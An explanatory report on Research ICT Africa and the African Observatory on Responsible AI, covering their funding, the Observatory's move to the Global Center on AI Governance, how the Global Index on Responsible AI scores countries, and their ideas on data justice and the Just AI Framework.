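# Research ICT Africa and the African Observatory on Responsible AI

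## What are Research ICT Africa and the African Observatory on Responsible AI?

Research ICT Africa (RIA) is a think tank in Cape Town that studies digital policy and regulation in Africa. The African Observatory on Responsible AI is a project for research, policy advice and training on how African countries should govern artificial intelligence. RIA hosted the Observatory in its first years, and the Global Center on AI Governance (GCG) has run it since 2024. Rachel Adams, the Observatory's project leader, founded GCG with Fola Adeleke. The main AI projects of both organisations receive funding from the same programme, Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D), which is one reason public sources are often unclear about which organisation did what.

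Research ICT Africa (RIA) is a non-profit that says it has spent two decades studying how Africans gain access to digital technology, who benefits from it and how states regulate it. The World Bank, the African Development Bank and UNESCO have paid it for research or training, and it has advised the governments of Mauritius, Namibia and South Africa.

Alison Gillwald, RIA's founding executive director, led it until 2025. She is an adjunct professor at the University of Cape Town. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Alison Gillwald*, she co-led work on data justice for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. In January 2025, RIA named Pria Chetty, who has worked on technology law and digital regulation for more than 20 years, as her successor (Research ICT Africa, 2025). Gillwald was to stay on as an adviser after a six-month handover, with the title Distinguished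 Fellow. Araba Sey, who worked on RIA's first AI project, is deputy director.

### AI4D and who pays for it

AI4D has had two phases with different backers. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in poorer countries, launched the first in December 2020 with Sida, the Swedish government's aid agency, and the two put in CAD 20 million over four years. IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research* lists five policy projects that came out of the first year's open calls. RIA was to act as an AI policy think tank for Southern Africa, and a law centre at Strathmore University in Kenya was to do the same for Eastern Africa. Niyel, an advocacy firm in Senegal, took on the French-speaking countries. The African Union Development Agency received money to draft a model AI policy. RIA also ran the fifth project, the Observatory, and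 was the only partner with two projects.

The second phase began in 2024 and runs to 2029. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) replaced Sida as IDRC's co-funder, and the programme expanded from Africa into Asia. AI4D puts the budget at CAD 100 million over five years. Most of that is British. FCDO's first annual review, *AI for Development* (2025), gives the ministry's share as £53 million of a total of £63.6 million. Research ICT Africa's *2026 Just AI Conference* names all three agencies as funders of a programme launched in 2020, although Sida funded only the first phase and FCDO only the second.

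### Three projects that are easy to confuse

RIA's first AI project, a mapping exercise, started before AI4D Africa existed. Research ICT Africa's *AI in Africa Policy (AI4D)* dates it from January 2020 to June 2021. IDRC supported the project, and readers could confuse it with the later grants because of the AI4D label in the title. The project aimed to find out where African governments and companies were using AI, and which laws, if any, protected people's rights when they did. AI4D's *AI in Africa Policy Project* cites a 2020 count in which only Kenya and Tunisia had AI strategies, and more than half of African countries had no data protection law.

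The plan included automated decision-making and digital inequality among its themes. The final report, *Mapping policy and capacity for artificial intelligence for development in Africa* (Sey, Razzano and colleagues, 2021), covers a narrower list: digital identity and biometrics, video surveillance, workforce skills, and a gender study of AI in financial technology. Sey is the first of four authors, but neither RIA's project page nor IDRC's library record identifies a project leader or gives the size of the grant.

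The Just AI project came next and has always belonged to RIA. It began as the Just AI Center, with Adams as principal investigator and CAD 1,247,800 in funding, according to AI4D's *Just AI Center*. The center was meant to give policymakers timely research on how AI could contribute to sustainable economies, what rules would detect and reduce new AI threats, and how to govern data. A second phase followed under RIA's newer leadership. As Gentech News' *Research ICT Africa Develops Just AI Framework for Africa* reported, Chetty and Sey wrote its central document, a set of questions for judging whether an AI system or policy is just.

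Research ICT Africa's *Africa Just AI* gives the project's dates as February 2021 to January 2026. The published grant amount probably covers only the first phase, because AI4D links it to the four-year partnership with Sida, and Research ICT Africa's project page gives no amount for the second. Work under the project's name continued after the official end date. The outputs listed on Research ICT Africa's *Just AI* include two policy briefs from August 2026, one on AI surveillance and one on how public procurement excludes small African firms from AI markets.

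The Observatory had a more outward-looking purpose. According to AI4D's *African Observatory on Responsible AI*, it was meant to make Africa "a leading voice in global debates", support locally suitable laws and train researchers. Its first research themes were AI's effects on race, gender and ethnicity, its effects on democracy and especially elections, and legislation to hold governments and companies to account. IDRC named Adams as project leader, but the AI4D page carries Gillwald's name, presumably because she headed the host organisation.

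The Observatory's starting date is slightly uncertain. The earliest post in *African Observatory on Responsible AI*, Research ICT Africa's (RIA's) collection of news about the project, is from May 2022. But the African Observatory on Responsible AI (2024) published a project report for 2021 to 2023, so the grant or the preparatory work probably started some months before that post. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects, still listed RIA as the Observatory's parent organisation in August 2023.

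AI4D's pages for the Observatory don't list a grant amount. IDRC gave a range of CAD 300,000 to CAD 1.2 million for its policy partners in that round. Its *MENA AI Observatory*, a sister project for the Middle East and North Africa, received CAD 1,199,000 over 36 months. The African Observatory may also have received a sum near the top of the range, but that is a guess.

### How the Observatory left RIA

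The early record also includes a third institution, South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC), a public research body that lists the project as its own. HSRC's *African Observatory on responsible AI* lists Adams as leader, with two colleagues, and names IDRC in the title. A second entry, *African Observatory on Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AORAI)*, lists Carolina Roscigno and Paul Plantinga as leaders. The most likely explanation is that the HSRC did part of the work while RIA held the main role, since Adams had posts at both and the plan from the start was to work through partners. Neither entry gives a date or describes tasks, so how the two institutions divided the work remains unclear.

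The Observatory's later move, to the Global Center on AI Governance (GCG), is easier to date. Research ICT Africa's collected posts about the Observatory end in November 2023. In GCG's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), Adams and Adeleke write that GCG was founded in early 2024 and report the Observatory's work for that year as GCG's own. So the Observatory moved around the turn of 2024, close to when FCDO's funding began that April.

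AI4D's staff profiles fit this account. AI4D's *Rachel Adams* and *Fola Adeleke* list the two as principal investigators of "AORAI II" and GCG as their employer. The exception is a later AI4D project page, also titled *African Observatory on Responsible AI*, which describes plans to build on the Observatory's existing role and still lists RIA as the responsible organisation. The page may be out of date, or the new grant may have begun at RIA before Adams left.

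More than one project seems to have moved with her, though the Just AI project stayed at RIA. RIA used to post under the Observatory's name about the Global Index on Responsible AI, which scores countries on how far they protect rights in governing AI. It also posted about a network of African and Asian policymakers and about the Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges, which funds research on development problems. GCG now produces the Global Index and acts as secretariat for the network, and the Gates Foundation hired it to support Grand Challenges researchers.

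GCG writes that "we established" the Observatory. That is fair as a description of Adams, but GCG did not exist when RIA launched the project. Neither the founders' note in GCG's first annual report nor the AI4D profiles explain why the Observatory moved. In the note, the founders write of building "more than just a research center" and do not mention RIA. A new round of funding was a convenient time for a project leader to take a project elsewhere, but the timing alone cannot show that this was the motive.

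Adams is chief executive of GCG, which calls itself "Africa's leading voice in AI policy and governance". She was a lead drafter of the African Union's AI strategy and wrote *The New Empire of AI* (2025), a book on AI and global inequality. In January 2026 she also became research professor and executive director at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. Adeleke is GCG's executive director and has also been an assistant professor at a Canadian business school since August 2025.

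### What the Observatory does now

The Global Center on AI Governance (GCG) has a team of 13, and the Observatory is one of its two flagship projects, alongside the Global Index. The most substantial research in its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) comes from a set of questions on AI that GCG wrote for the South African Social Attitudes Survey, a nationally representative study that the HSRC conducts among people aged 16 and over. Of the 3,095 people interviewed, about two-thirds had at best a very limited understanding of what "AI" refers to. African policymakers seldom have original data of this kind, although so far it covers only South Africa. GCG hopes to repeat the survey in other countries.

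Much of the rest is teaching. GCG planned a free online course, *Introduction to Responsible AI*, for 200 people and raised the intake to more than 1,000 after receiving many applications. Those are registrations, and completion rates for free online courses tend to be low. GCG also runs smaller, paid certificate courses with the universities of Cape Town and Pretoria, whose first editions in 2024 had 20 and 50 participants. The Observatory's budget funds scholarships for some African women to attend, including five awarded in 2025.

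The Observatory's website has a map of AI projects across Africa, which visitors can filter by region, sector or UN development goal. GCG also launched *The Algorithmic Review*, an online publication edited by its researcher Samuel Segun, which ran eight articles in the year. GCG describes the articles as peer-reviewed in one place and as explanatory journalism in another. The second description seems closer to the publication's stated purpose of making expert analysis easier to read than an academic paper.

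Less visibly, the Observatory helps run AI4D itself. FCDO reports a grant for it to work with Niyel to coordinate the programme's regional policy hubs, so that their advice to governments does not conflict. It also helps share knowledge among grantees and keep the AI4D website up to date. In October 2025, GCG helped bring more than 150 people from AI4D projects to Cape Town.

### Foreign money and independence

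Both organisations object to the way outsiders shape African AI. RIA argues that Africa supplies resources, data and labour to the global AI industry but has little influence over the technology or over who profits from it. Adams writes that AI's future cannot be left to those with the most technological power. Yet both depend on foreign funders to make this case. RIA's largest known grant in this period came from the Gates Foundation, whose *Research ICT Africa* (2021) records $2,999,490 over 62 months for surveys on digital inclusion. That is more than twice the published sum for Just AI, even before converting the currencies. GCG lists seven funders for 2025–26, of which only South Africa's science ministry is African.

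Depending on donors in this way carries practical risks even if they never interfere with findings, including the risk that they leave. Sida was no longer a funder by the second phase, and FCDO mentions co-funding for a computing project from the American aid agency USAID "prior to its restructure".

A subtler problem is how FCDO measures success. One of AI4D's two intended outcomes is better AI policy, which it measures by the number of African and Asian countries that improve their score on the Global Index. GCG produces the index with AI4D money. It also runs the Observatory, which AI4D pays to influence policy in some of the same countries, and FCDO expects that influence to help raise their scores. The programme anticipated "a positive result" before data collection for the second edition had begun. GCG is therefore assessing its funder's work and, indirectly, its own. It has some protection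 against bias, since it recruited more than 150 researchers to collect and validate the data and planned to publish all the evidence, but an indicator from an organisation with no stake in the result would be better.

Company money raises the same worry more sharply, and the two organisations differ in how much of it they take. RIA's profile lists foundations, aid agencies, multilateral bodies and governments among its donors and clients, and the closest to a technology company is Mozilla. GCG has worked repeatedly for Google and Meta. Meta commissioned GCG's 2024 study of the AI landscape in Africa, which came with three policy briefs, two of them on open-source AI. At the time, Meta was the best-known American company giving its language models away. In 2025 Meta's regional public policy team commissioned a second report, on aligning AI governance across Africa, the Middle East and Turkey.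 Ololade Shyllon, a human rights lawyer who directs Meta's privacy and data policy for that region, sits on GCG's advisory board. GCG says her job at Meta includes leading the company's advocacy on data protection.

The Google work is harder to defend. Google commissioned GCG to write model frameworks for testing AI under a regulator's supervision and for cross-border cooperation on data protection. The commission also included a training toolkit for African data protection authorities, with a pilot for South Africa's Information Regulator. These authorities would investigate Google if it broke the law. A reasonable defence is that their officials need training, few others are offering to pay for it, and GCG openly names the company behind each commission. However, the annual report lists Google and Meta under "Partners", not "Funders", so a reader who checks only the list of funders would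 miss them.

The programme's premise that AI is a good tool for development is also disputed, including by some people whom AI4D funds. RIA contends that the usual talk of ethics, safety and risk leaves out the economic inequalities built into the AI industry. In April 2025, two GCG researchers, Selamawit Engida Abdella and Ayantola Alayande, published an article asking whether African countries racing to write AI strategies were "putting the cart before the horse".

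AI4D's description of its work partly answers these objections. The programme acknowledges that AI can entrench inequality, threaten jobs and help governments spy on people, and it responds by funding local experts who can steer the technology towards better uses. This addresses who should be in charge, but not whether AI delivers enough to justify the effort. FCDO's review lists the idea that AI can "solve persistent social and economic challenges" among its assumptions. The Gates Foundation paid a group of experts under GCG to examine a similar claim for generative AI through 50 projects in poorer countries. The resulting journal article, which has almost 70 authors, reported real promise but also serious barriers to building systems that suit local conditions.

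AI4D's own results were still limited when FCDO reviewed them in April 2025. The ministry counted 1,100 people reached during the year and one innovation operating at scale, the Kenyan organisation Jacaranda Health's messaging service for mothers. The second phase was only a year old, and FCDO had treated that year mainly as time to set up projects.

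## How do they judge a country's readiness for AI?

RIA and GCG both object that rich countries and technology companies have largely set the terms on which other countries are judged ready for AI. RIA responded with policy briefs calling for an African definition of readiness. Adams and her colleagues built their own ranking, the Global Index. African countries do badly in it, as they do in the older rankings.

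### RIA's early briefs

The themes of RIA's 2020–2021 mapping project included digital identity and video surveillance. Governments often use both on their own citizens, which suggests that the team saw protection from the state as part of readiness, alongside workforce skills. Sey and colleagues considered gender in every theme. The team made its case about readiness in a policy brief, while its final report mostly describes the project's activities and links to separate papers.

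Sey, Naila Govan-Vassen, Alison Gillwald and Alex Comninos wrote that brief. According to AI4D's summary, they argued that multinational companies, their foundations and commercial analysts dominated the debate on AI ethics and favoured self-regulation out of self-interest. They had a higher opinion of the multilateral bodies, researchers and activists working on the subject in richer countries, but did not want rich countries to write the rules alone. They wrote that readiness "can and should have different configurations and structures of power". This is mainly a claim about who should define readiness. They thought that what an African definition would contain still needed research.

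The brief's counts of AI strategies and data protection laws are out of date, as is its figure of five ratifications for the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data. Paul Kimumwe of CIPESA, a digital rights organisation in Uganda, reports that 40 countries had data protection laws in 2026 and 16 had ratified the convention, which came into force in June 2023. He names 12 countries with AI policies or strategies and implies there are others.

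The count of strategies, which included only Kenya and Tunisia, was probably wrong even in 2020. The brief took it from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy that ranks governments on AI readiness, in the kind of index RIA was criticising. But Diallo, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Case studies of AI policy development in Africa* that Mauritius had published a strategy in 2018 and Egypt in 2019. Kenya adopted its national strategy only in 2025, according to Kimumwe, so the 2020 count presumably relied on an earlier document. The error is easy to make because it is often unclear whether a draft, or a chapter in a wider digital plan, counts as a strategy.

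In RIA's brief *An African perspective on gender and artificial intelligence needs African data*, Sey and Ahmed (2020) argued that algorithms learn from records that have historically left out women and other marginalised groups, and can therefore repeat old biases or create new ones. Most of the research on this was Western. Sey and Ahmed asked African governments to collect data on AI separately for men and women, to support research on how its effects differ between them, and to check whether foreign data apply locally. The brief offered little evidence of its own, but gender equality later became one of the themes in the Global Index.

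### How a conventional index works

*The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) reviews nine AI indexes, including Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index. The index's 2022 edition scored 181 countries on 39 indicators, grouped into three pillars: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. A country's total is the plain average of its three pillar scores. Mauritius, the highest-ranked African country that year, scored 68.65 for government, 31.16 for the technology sector, and 60.34 for data and infrastructure. Its total of 53.38 placed it 57th in the world.

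Many of the indicators come from datasets that other organisations compile for other purposes. This makes it easy to cover nearly every country, but any gaps in those datasets carry over into the index.

Diallo and colleagues checked how much this matters for Africa. Oxford Insights covered 52 of the African Union's 55 members, far more than its rivals. Stanford University's AI Index covered 16. But the data underlying Oxford Insights' scores had gaps. Its indicator for the quality of engineering education used a world university ranking in which the only African universities were in South Africa and Egypt. Its open data indicator used a source that covered just 23 African countries, and Oxford Insights gave every country missing from that source a zero, treating missing data as a lack of open data.

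This supports part of RIA's objection. Scoring missing data as zero is a mistake, and it lowers the scores of poorly studied countries, many of them African. But one zero among 39 indicators is unlikely to lower a country's score by more than a few points, and Angola, one of the four countries in the study, was almost 29 points behind Mauritius. The zeros also affect poorly studied countries on other continents.

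The case studies found that a country's score could be too low or too high. In Kenya, the researchers thought a middling score for government did not reflect how much political effort and money the state had put into making AI easier to adopt. In Mauritius, they found weak data protection rules despite a good score for data and infrastructure. A better index could therefore lower some African scores and raise others.

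None of the paper's authors lists RIA or GCG as an employer, and one works at Meta. But the paper is not wholly independent of the Observatory. It praises the Observatory as a remedy for Africa's poor treatment in global assessments, and it came out of a conference series in which the Observatory led a track on African AI policy in 2024. The paper tests only the quality of existing indicators. Four case studies could not settle whether African conditions call for a different idea of readiness altogether.

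Diallo and colleagues recommend closer, qualitative reading of each country's laws and plans. The Observatory has done this kind of work for UNESCO, whose Readiness Assessment Methodology helps governments review their laws, skills and institutions against UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. According to the Global Center on AI Governance, UNESCO appointed the Observatory to lead assessments in nine countries in Southern and Eastern Africa, including Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa. Each assessment involves consulting ministries and local experts, and ends in recommendations. The team did not complete the fourth assessment until early 2025 or later.

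### The Global Index, step by step

The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) combines the two approaches. Local researchers read the documents, and a formula turns their answers into a ranking. IDRC's *Global Index on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* records a grant of CAD 2,998,974 over 27 months for the first edition and a small grants programme, funded by IDRC and Canada's foreign ministry. USAID also contributed.

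Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2024), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024*, define responsible AI as AI that people design, use and govern with respect for all human rights and for the principles of AI ethics. The first edition divided this into 19 themes, such as children's rights, public procurement, and access to a remedy when AI causes harm. For each theme, researchers looked for three kinds of evidence, which the index calls pillars:

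- government frameworks, meaning national laws, policies, strategies or guidelines
- government actions, meaning steps to carry out those frameworks, or other official initiatives
- the work of non-state actors, meaning universities, civil society groups and companies.

A researcher in each of the 138 countries answered 1,862 questions, 98 for each of the 19 themes, about the period from November 2021 to November 2023. Reviewers checked the answers. *Strengthening AI governance* (Kumar, Upadhyay and Ramsamy, 2025), which reanalysed the data, reports that the index team converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged them across the themes to get one number for each pillar.

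The team then multiplied these numbers by a coefficient for each country, based on World Bank and Freedom House ratings of such things as the rule of law, corruption and freedom of expression. This is meant to mark down laws that a weak state is unlikely to enforce, and civic work in places where activists cannot operate freely. The lowest possible coefficient is 0.25, so a country with 60 points for its frameworks could end up with 15. Frameworks and actions each count for 40% of the total, and non-state actors count for 20%.

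GIRAI (2026), a Spanish version of the first edition's report, has the full table of results, in which the pillar scores already include the coefficients. For South Africa the sum is:

(0.4 × 3.26) + (0.4 × 31.50) + (0.2 × 68.53) = 1.30 + 12.60 + 13.71 = 27.61

| Country | Frameworks | Actions | Non-state actors | Total | World rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 3.26 | 31.50 | 68.53 | 27.61 | 42 |
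| Nigeria | 3.90 | 6.97 | 14.31 | 7.21 | 80 |
| Mauritius | 7.53 | 7.40 | 1.62 | 6.29 | 85 |
| Ghana | 0.00 | 9.39 | 12.50 | 6.26 | 86 |

South Africa came first in Africa in the index with almost no government rules on AI. Half of its total came from the pillar for non-state actors, which has the smallest weight and on which it ranked sixth in the world. RIA, one of the index's partner organisations, is itself a South African non-state actor that works on AI, so its own work may have helped to raise the country's score. Mauritius, first in Africa on Oxford Insights' 2022 list, had more than twice South Africa's score for frameworks but came 85th overall in the index, with very little activity outside government.

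The coefficients weaken the claim that the index is an alternative to outside judgements of Africa. Ratings from the World Bank and Freedom House, both based in Washington, can remove up to three-quarters of the points given for a local researcher's evidence. There is still a good case for some adjustment, because otherwise a government could score well by publishing laws it could not enforce or did not intend to. But the adjusted scores combine local evidence with conventional governance ratings, and the pillar scores in the main table do not show how much of a low score comes from each.

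Using local researchers does not solve the problem of missing evidence either. Ghana scored zero for frameworks, although Kimumwe dates its national AI strategy to October 2022, well within the period the index covered. The researcher may have missed the strategy, or the government may not have formally adopted or published it by then. A country still gets a zero when nobody finds a qualifying document, much as in Oxford Insights' index.

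### What the first edition found

Africa had the lowest average of any region, 5.83 out of 100, just below the Caribbean. Worldwide, 39% of countries had a national AI strategy, but Adams and colleagues found that most of these were unenforceable and that few included a broader range of principles for responsible AI. Only 35 of the 138 countries had a framework that provided a remedy for people harmed by AI, and only 24 had one on gender. Non-state groups were often ahead of governments. They were working on gender and AI in 67 countries, and the Global Center on AI Governance found groups working on some aspect of responsible AI in 30 of the 41 African countries in the index.

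International cooperation was the highest-scoring theme in every region, largely because countries could cite their adoption of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. All 193 UNESCO member states had adopted it, so adoption is weak evidence of what any one of them has done since.

The index's main acknowledged limit is that it does not measure whether a country's AI systems are responsible or how well its laws work. It uses government actions as a rough guide to whether the laws have any effect. Kumar and colleagues add that relying on public documents may reward governments for transparency, whether or not their policies protect anyone.

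### The second edition

GCG had planned an annual index, but the second edition took two years. It covers 135 countries, 39 of them African, from November 2023 to September 2025. GCG released it in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, as Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people* reported.

The method changed a good deal after the first edition. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the three pillars are now AI policy, civil society engagement and "enabling conditions". Five new dimensions, including labour and skills and the use of AI in public services, replace the three that grouped the first edition's themes. Researchers also recorded more carefully whether a government had acted on its policies, such as by setting up an oversight body or providing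 a budget. This responds to the criticism that the first edition mostly counted documents.

The results justify the change, because researchers found evidence of implementation for only 55% of the frameworks in force, and for 45% in the Global South. Africa again had the lowest regional average, 22 against a world average of about 35. Researchers documented 170 cases of a framework covering a policy area in the 39 African countries, but only 21% were legally enforceable, less than one per country. African governments had implemented about two-thirds of their frameworks on labour and skills, the only area where they beat the world average, and about a fifth of those on ethics and sustainability.

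A country can also score well and still have serious abuses. Kenya and Ghana came third and fourth in Africa, but GCG names them, along with Uganda, as countries with documented cases of AI that poses an unacceptable risk. Funding is another weak point. Kimumwe notes that Kenya costed its AI strategy at 152 billion shillings over five years, but its 2026/27 budget contains no dedicated funding for it.

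### Can the two editions be compared?

*Nigeria Ranks First In Africa On Latest Global AI Index* (Odoh, 2026) reported that Nigeria's communications ministry credited its own "deliberate and strategic efforts" for the country's rise from 80th place to 38th, and from 7.21 points to 45.93. The scores of other countries suggest that much of the gain in points came from the index's new method.

| Country | First edition | Second edition |
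|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 7.21 | 45.93 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 7.40 | 51.64 |
| Kenya | 8.79 | 39.53 |
| Egypt | 15.79 | 41.26 |
| Singapore | 53.77 | 45.21 |
| United States | 72.81 | 53.34 |
| Netherlands | 86.16 | 69.58 |

It is hard to believe that Kyrgyzstan became seven times better at governing AI in two years while the Netherlands got markedly worse. Some of the changes in score may be real. The Trump administration revoked the main American order on AI safety in January 2025, and the new method did not simply lower every high score, since France and Italy both rose by more than 10 points. But the average African score almost quadrupled, and new laws and programmes are unlikely to account for most of that increase.

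Ranks are safer to compare than points, and there is other evidence that Nigeria improved. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* (2026) reports that GCG credited the national AI strategy, a large skills programme, and data protection rules with extra safeguards for children. Buza and Taha (2026) date the strategy to September 2025, the last month the index covered, so GCG credited Nigeria for a plan it had barely begun to carry out. TechCabal's *Nigeria becomes Africa’s highest-ranked country for Responsible AI* (2026) notes that Oxford Insights also moved Nigeria up, from 103rd to 72nd. Sub-Saharan Africa still came last of nine regions in the Oxford Insights index.

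South Africa led Africa in the first edition, but GCG does not list it among the six African countries above the world average in the second. This fits its earlier profile of strong civil society and few rules, although a change in the weights could also have caused the drop.

The comparison matters for AI4D because FCDO judges the programme partly by how many countries improve their scores on the index. A change of method that raises most low scores would make the programme look successful regardless of what governments had done. Global Center on AI Governance's *Open Call* (2025), an advertisement for web developers, promised comparisons over time. To make these comparisons fair, GCG would need to rescore the first edition's evidence under the new rules or compare only the questions that appear in both editions.

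GCG's press release reports how many of the index's topics a country's frameworks cover. The average rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the North. If GCG used the same list of topics both times, these counts are better evidence of progress than the scores, and they show a smaller change. Most of the new coverage in the South is non-binding.

### What the public knows

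All of these measures assess institutions. *Beyond the Hype*, by Leah Junck and Imani Maliti, instead reports on the Observatory's survey of South Africans. GCG's questions covered awareness and perceptions of AI, and the analysis paid particular attention to differences between women and men. Sey and Ahmed had asked for this kind of data five years earlier.

The main finding, that about two-thirds of South Africans have a very limited grasp of what "AI" means, is fairly solid. With 3,095 interviews, the margin of sampling error is around two percentage points, or somewhat more if the interviews were clustered by area, as they usually are in national surveys. But the finding measures familiarity with a term, and people can use a chatbot or have an algorithm reject their loan application without knowing what the technology is called.

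Despite this finding, South Africa ranked sixth in the world for non-state work on AI. Universities and civil society groups can be very active without most of the public hearing about it, and the first edition gave credit for the activity. Its theme on public participation and awareness recorded policies and projects rather than what people knew. The second edition has an indicator for AI literacy, but the headline figures again count government effort: 71 countries have some framework for it and 106 show some activity. A survey like South Africa's could test whether people are learning from those programmes.

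## What do they mean by data justice?

Data justice means fairness in who appears in data, who controls it, who gains from it and who is harmed by it. Data protection is narrower. It limits how organisations collect, store and use information about identifiable people, but a system can respect those limits and still treat people unjustly.

Suppose a government introduces a biometric ID that people need to collect a pension or use a public clinic. Officials explain why they want everyone's fingerprints and photographs, store them securely and correct mistakes on request. But the scanners often can't read the worn fingertips of elderly farm workers, some of whom lose their pensions. The foreign company that supplied the system strips the names from its records and uses them to improve its software. It then sells the better version around the world and charges full price to the country whose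 people provided the data.

In its 2023 submission to the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy then in preparation, RIA says that African governments are rapidly adopting AI-driven ID systems to make services more efficient and prevent identity theft. The passage on biometric ID is mostly about hacking and the sharing of data with third parties, which are ordinary data protection problems. RIA's broader ideas about justice are in another part of the submission, and many of them came from a project outside AI4D.

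### Where the idea came from

Researchers at Cardiff University and Tilburg University did much of the early work on data justice. According to the *Advancing data justice research and practice* interim report, they wanted to move beyond a preoccupation with individual privacy and algorithmic fairness, and to study inequality, discrimination and exploitation. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) commissioned the Alan Turing Institute in Britain to review this literature for its own data justice project.

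Alison Gillwald co-led that project with Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University. It was not an AI4D project, although some of the same people and organisations took part in both. GPAI's *Data justice in practice guide for developers* lists Araba Sey as an advisory board member. The Strathmore law centre, one of the 12 partner organisations, also had an AI4D grant.

Gillwald, Howson and colleagues (2022) turned the theory into advice for governments in the project's *Data Justice Policy Brief*. They start from the fact that data is worth little until someone has a lot of it. One person's fingerprint has almost no commercial value, but millions of prints can train a system to recognise patterns. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) give people rights over data that identifies them. Most of these rights no longer apply once a company removes the identifying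 details and pools the records, and the pooled data may be worth more to the company than the originals. The GDPR also lets people take their data to another company, but they can do little with only their own records.

Some harms also affect groups. If developers train face recognition software on too few photographs of black women, the software will recognise black women less reliably. A black woman whose photograph was never in the dataset has no privacy complaint, but an ID system that uses the software may still turn her away.

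Gillwald and colleagues therefore want collective rights in data. A city's ridehail drivers or a region's farmers could demand access to data about their group and have a say in how others use it, perhaps through a trust or cooperative that manages the data. The brief also recommends a right for workers to move their ratings between platforms, competition rules against hoarding data, and ways for groups to seek redress.

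The brief somewhat understates what existing law can do. The GDPR requires fair processing and accurate data, and it restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone. Under a similar law, a farm worker who lost her pension because of a faulty scan could probably bring a case. She would have far less chance of claiming part of the supplier's profits, so the argument for new rights is stronger for economic rights.

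It is also unclear who would exercise collective rights. Ridehail drivers could elect representatives, but a national ID database covers everyone, and the obvious body to act for everyone is the government that runs the database. Gillwald and colleagues support national sovereignty over data, but warn that governments could use it to control dissent. They also warn that rules to keep data inside a country could become unproductive protectionism or give the state more power over citizens without benefiting them.

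RIA carried much of this into its UN submission, whose contributors included Gillwald, Sey and Rachel Adams. The submission supports four economic rights:

- to benefit from one's data and avoid economic harm
- to gain access to it, including on behalf of a third party of one's choice
- to have appropriate representation in data, which includes a right to stay out of it
- to take part in governing data and the economic systems that use it.

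The third right is hard to apply to an ID system because the farm workers need the system to recognise them, while a member of a persecuted minority may have good reason to avoid registering. A government can respect both wishes only if it keeps another way to claim a pension, such as a paper card, which costs money and weakens the system's protection against fraud. RIA does not explain how to balance these aims. It does consider using biometric data to predict who will commit crimes inherently unjust, and wants governments never to permit it.

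### Does AI widen global inequality?

In *The New Empire of AI*, Adams makes a similar argument about the whole AI industry. She argues that AI is widening the gap between rich and poor countries, and compares the industry to colonial empires because poorer countries supply raw materials, data and cheap labour while most of the wealth and power accumulates elsewhere.

There is good evidence that ownership is very unequal. Gillwald and colleagues cite a 2019 UN estimate that American and Chinese companies accounted for over 90% of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms, while Africa and Latin America together accounted for 1%. Workers in poorer countries label data and moderate content for these companies, often with little job security, and it can be unclear which country's labour law protects them. The University of Cape Town's *AI in Africa* (2025) adds that large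 informal labour markets and weak social safety nets make job losses from AI more dangerous in African countries. Political influence is also uneven. Research ICT Africa's *Beyond fairness* cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 countries took part in none of the major international AI governance initiatives.

But the market value of companies shows who owns the technology, and users may gain a great deal from foreign-owned products. AI could also widen the gap between countries while making people in all of them better off. For a patient who gets a correct diagnosis from an American model, the diagnosis may matter more than the gap. Adams's concern about power would remain, since a country that depends on a few foreign suppliers has little protection if they raise prices or withdraw a service.

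The comparison with empire is also imperfect. Colonial rulers took resources by force, whereas African governments generally choose to buy AI systems, and some use them against their own citizens. Blaming only foreign companies would overlook those governments' responsibility.

### The Just AI Framework

RIA's Just AI project made these concerns about data part of a broader theory of AI governance. Connected by Data's *Africa Just AI Project* describes a partnership in which the organisation helped RIA lead research on data justice and public participation, with a particular interest in African traditions of collective decision-making.

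By its first Just AI conference, held in Cape Town on 27–28 June 2024, RIA was openly critical of the idea of "responsible AI". In the call for papers, which AI4D published, RIA warned that a focus on individual rights and ethical compliance would not necessarily lead to just outcomes. The criticism was awkward for RIA, which had until recently hosted an observatory and helped with an index that both had "responsible AI" in their names. RIA's *The future of AI in Africa must be just* reports that the conference papers ranged from AI-generated disinformation to data justice in healthcare and social protection, and that contributors favoured collective rights and structural change.

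The Just AI Framework followed in October 2025. Chetty and Sey, in *RIA Just AI Framework of Inquiry*, set out nine lines of questioning for people who design, regulate or study AI. RIA's accounts of the framework and its applications cover at least these eight concerns, under slightly varying names:

| Concern | What someone using the framework examines |
|---|---|
| Structural inequality | Whether AI will reinforce existing inequalities or help to correct them |
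| Human rights | Whether a policy puts the full range of rights first |
| Democratic governance | Whether the public can influence decisions and hold someone accountable |
| Sustainability | Effects on the environment, and on the jobs and communities that depend on it |
| Data justice | Who controls the data and how it represents people |
| Economic justice | Who captures the value that AI creates |
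| Inclusion | Whether marginalised groups help to shape the system |
| Relational ethics | Whether the design reflects care, local knowledge and people's circumstances |

Epistemic justice, or whose knowledge counts, also appears in RIA's work and may be the ninth.

An official reviewing the ID system for structural inequality would compare failure rates between groups and check whether the people the scanners reject are already poor. To review it for economic justice, the official would check whether the contract lets the supplier reuse the records and, if so, whether the country gets a discount or a share of the revenue. An ordinary privacy review could easily miss these terms. For democratic governance, the official would ask whether pensioners had any say before the purchase and who could suspend the system if it began to fail.

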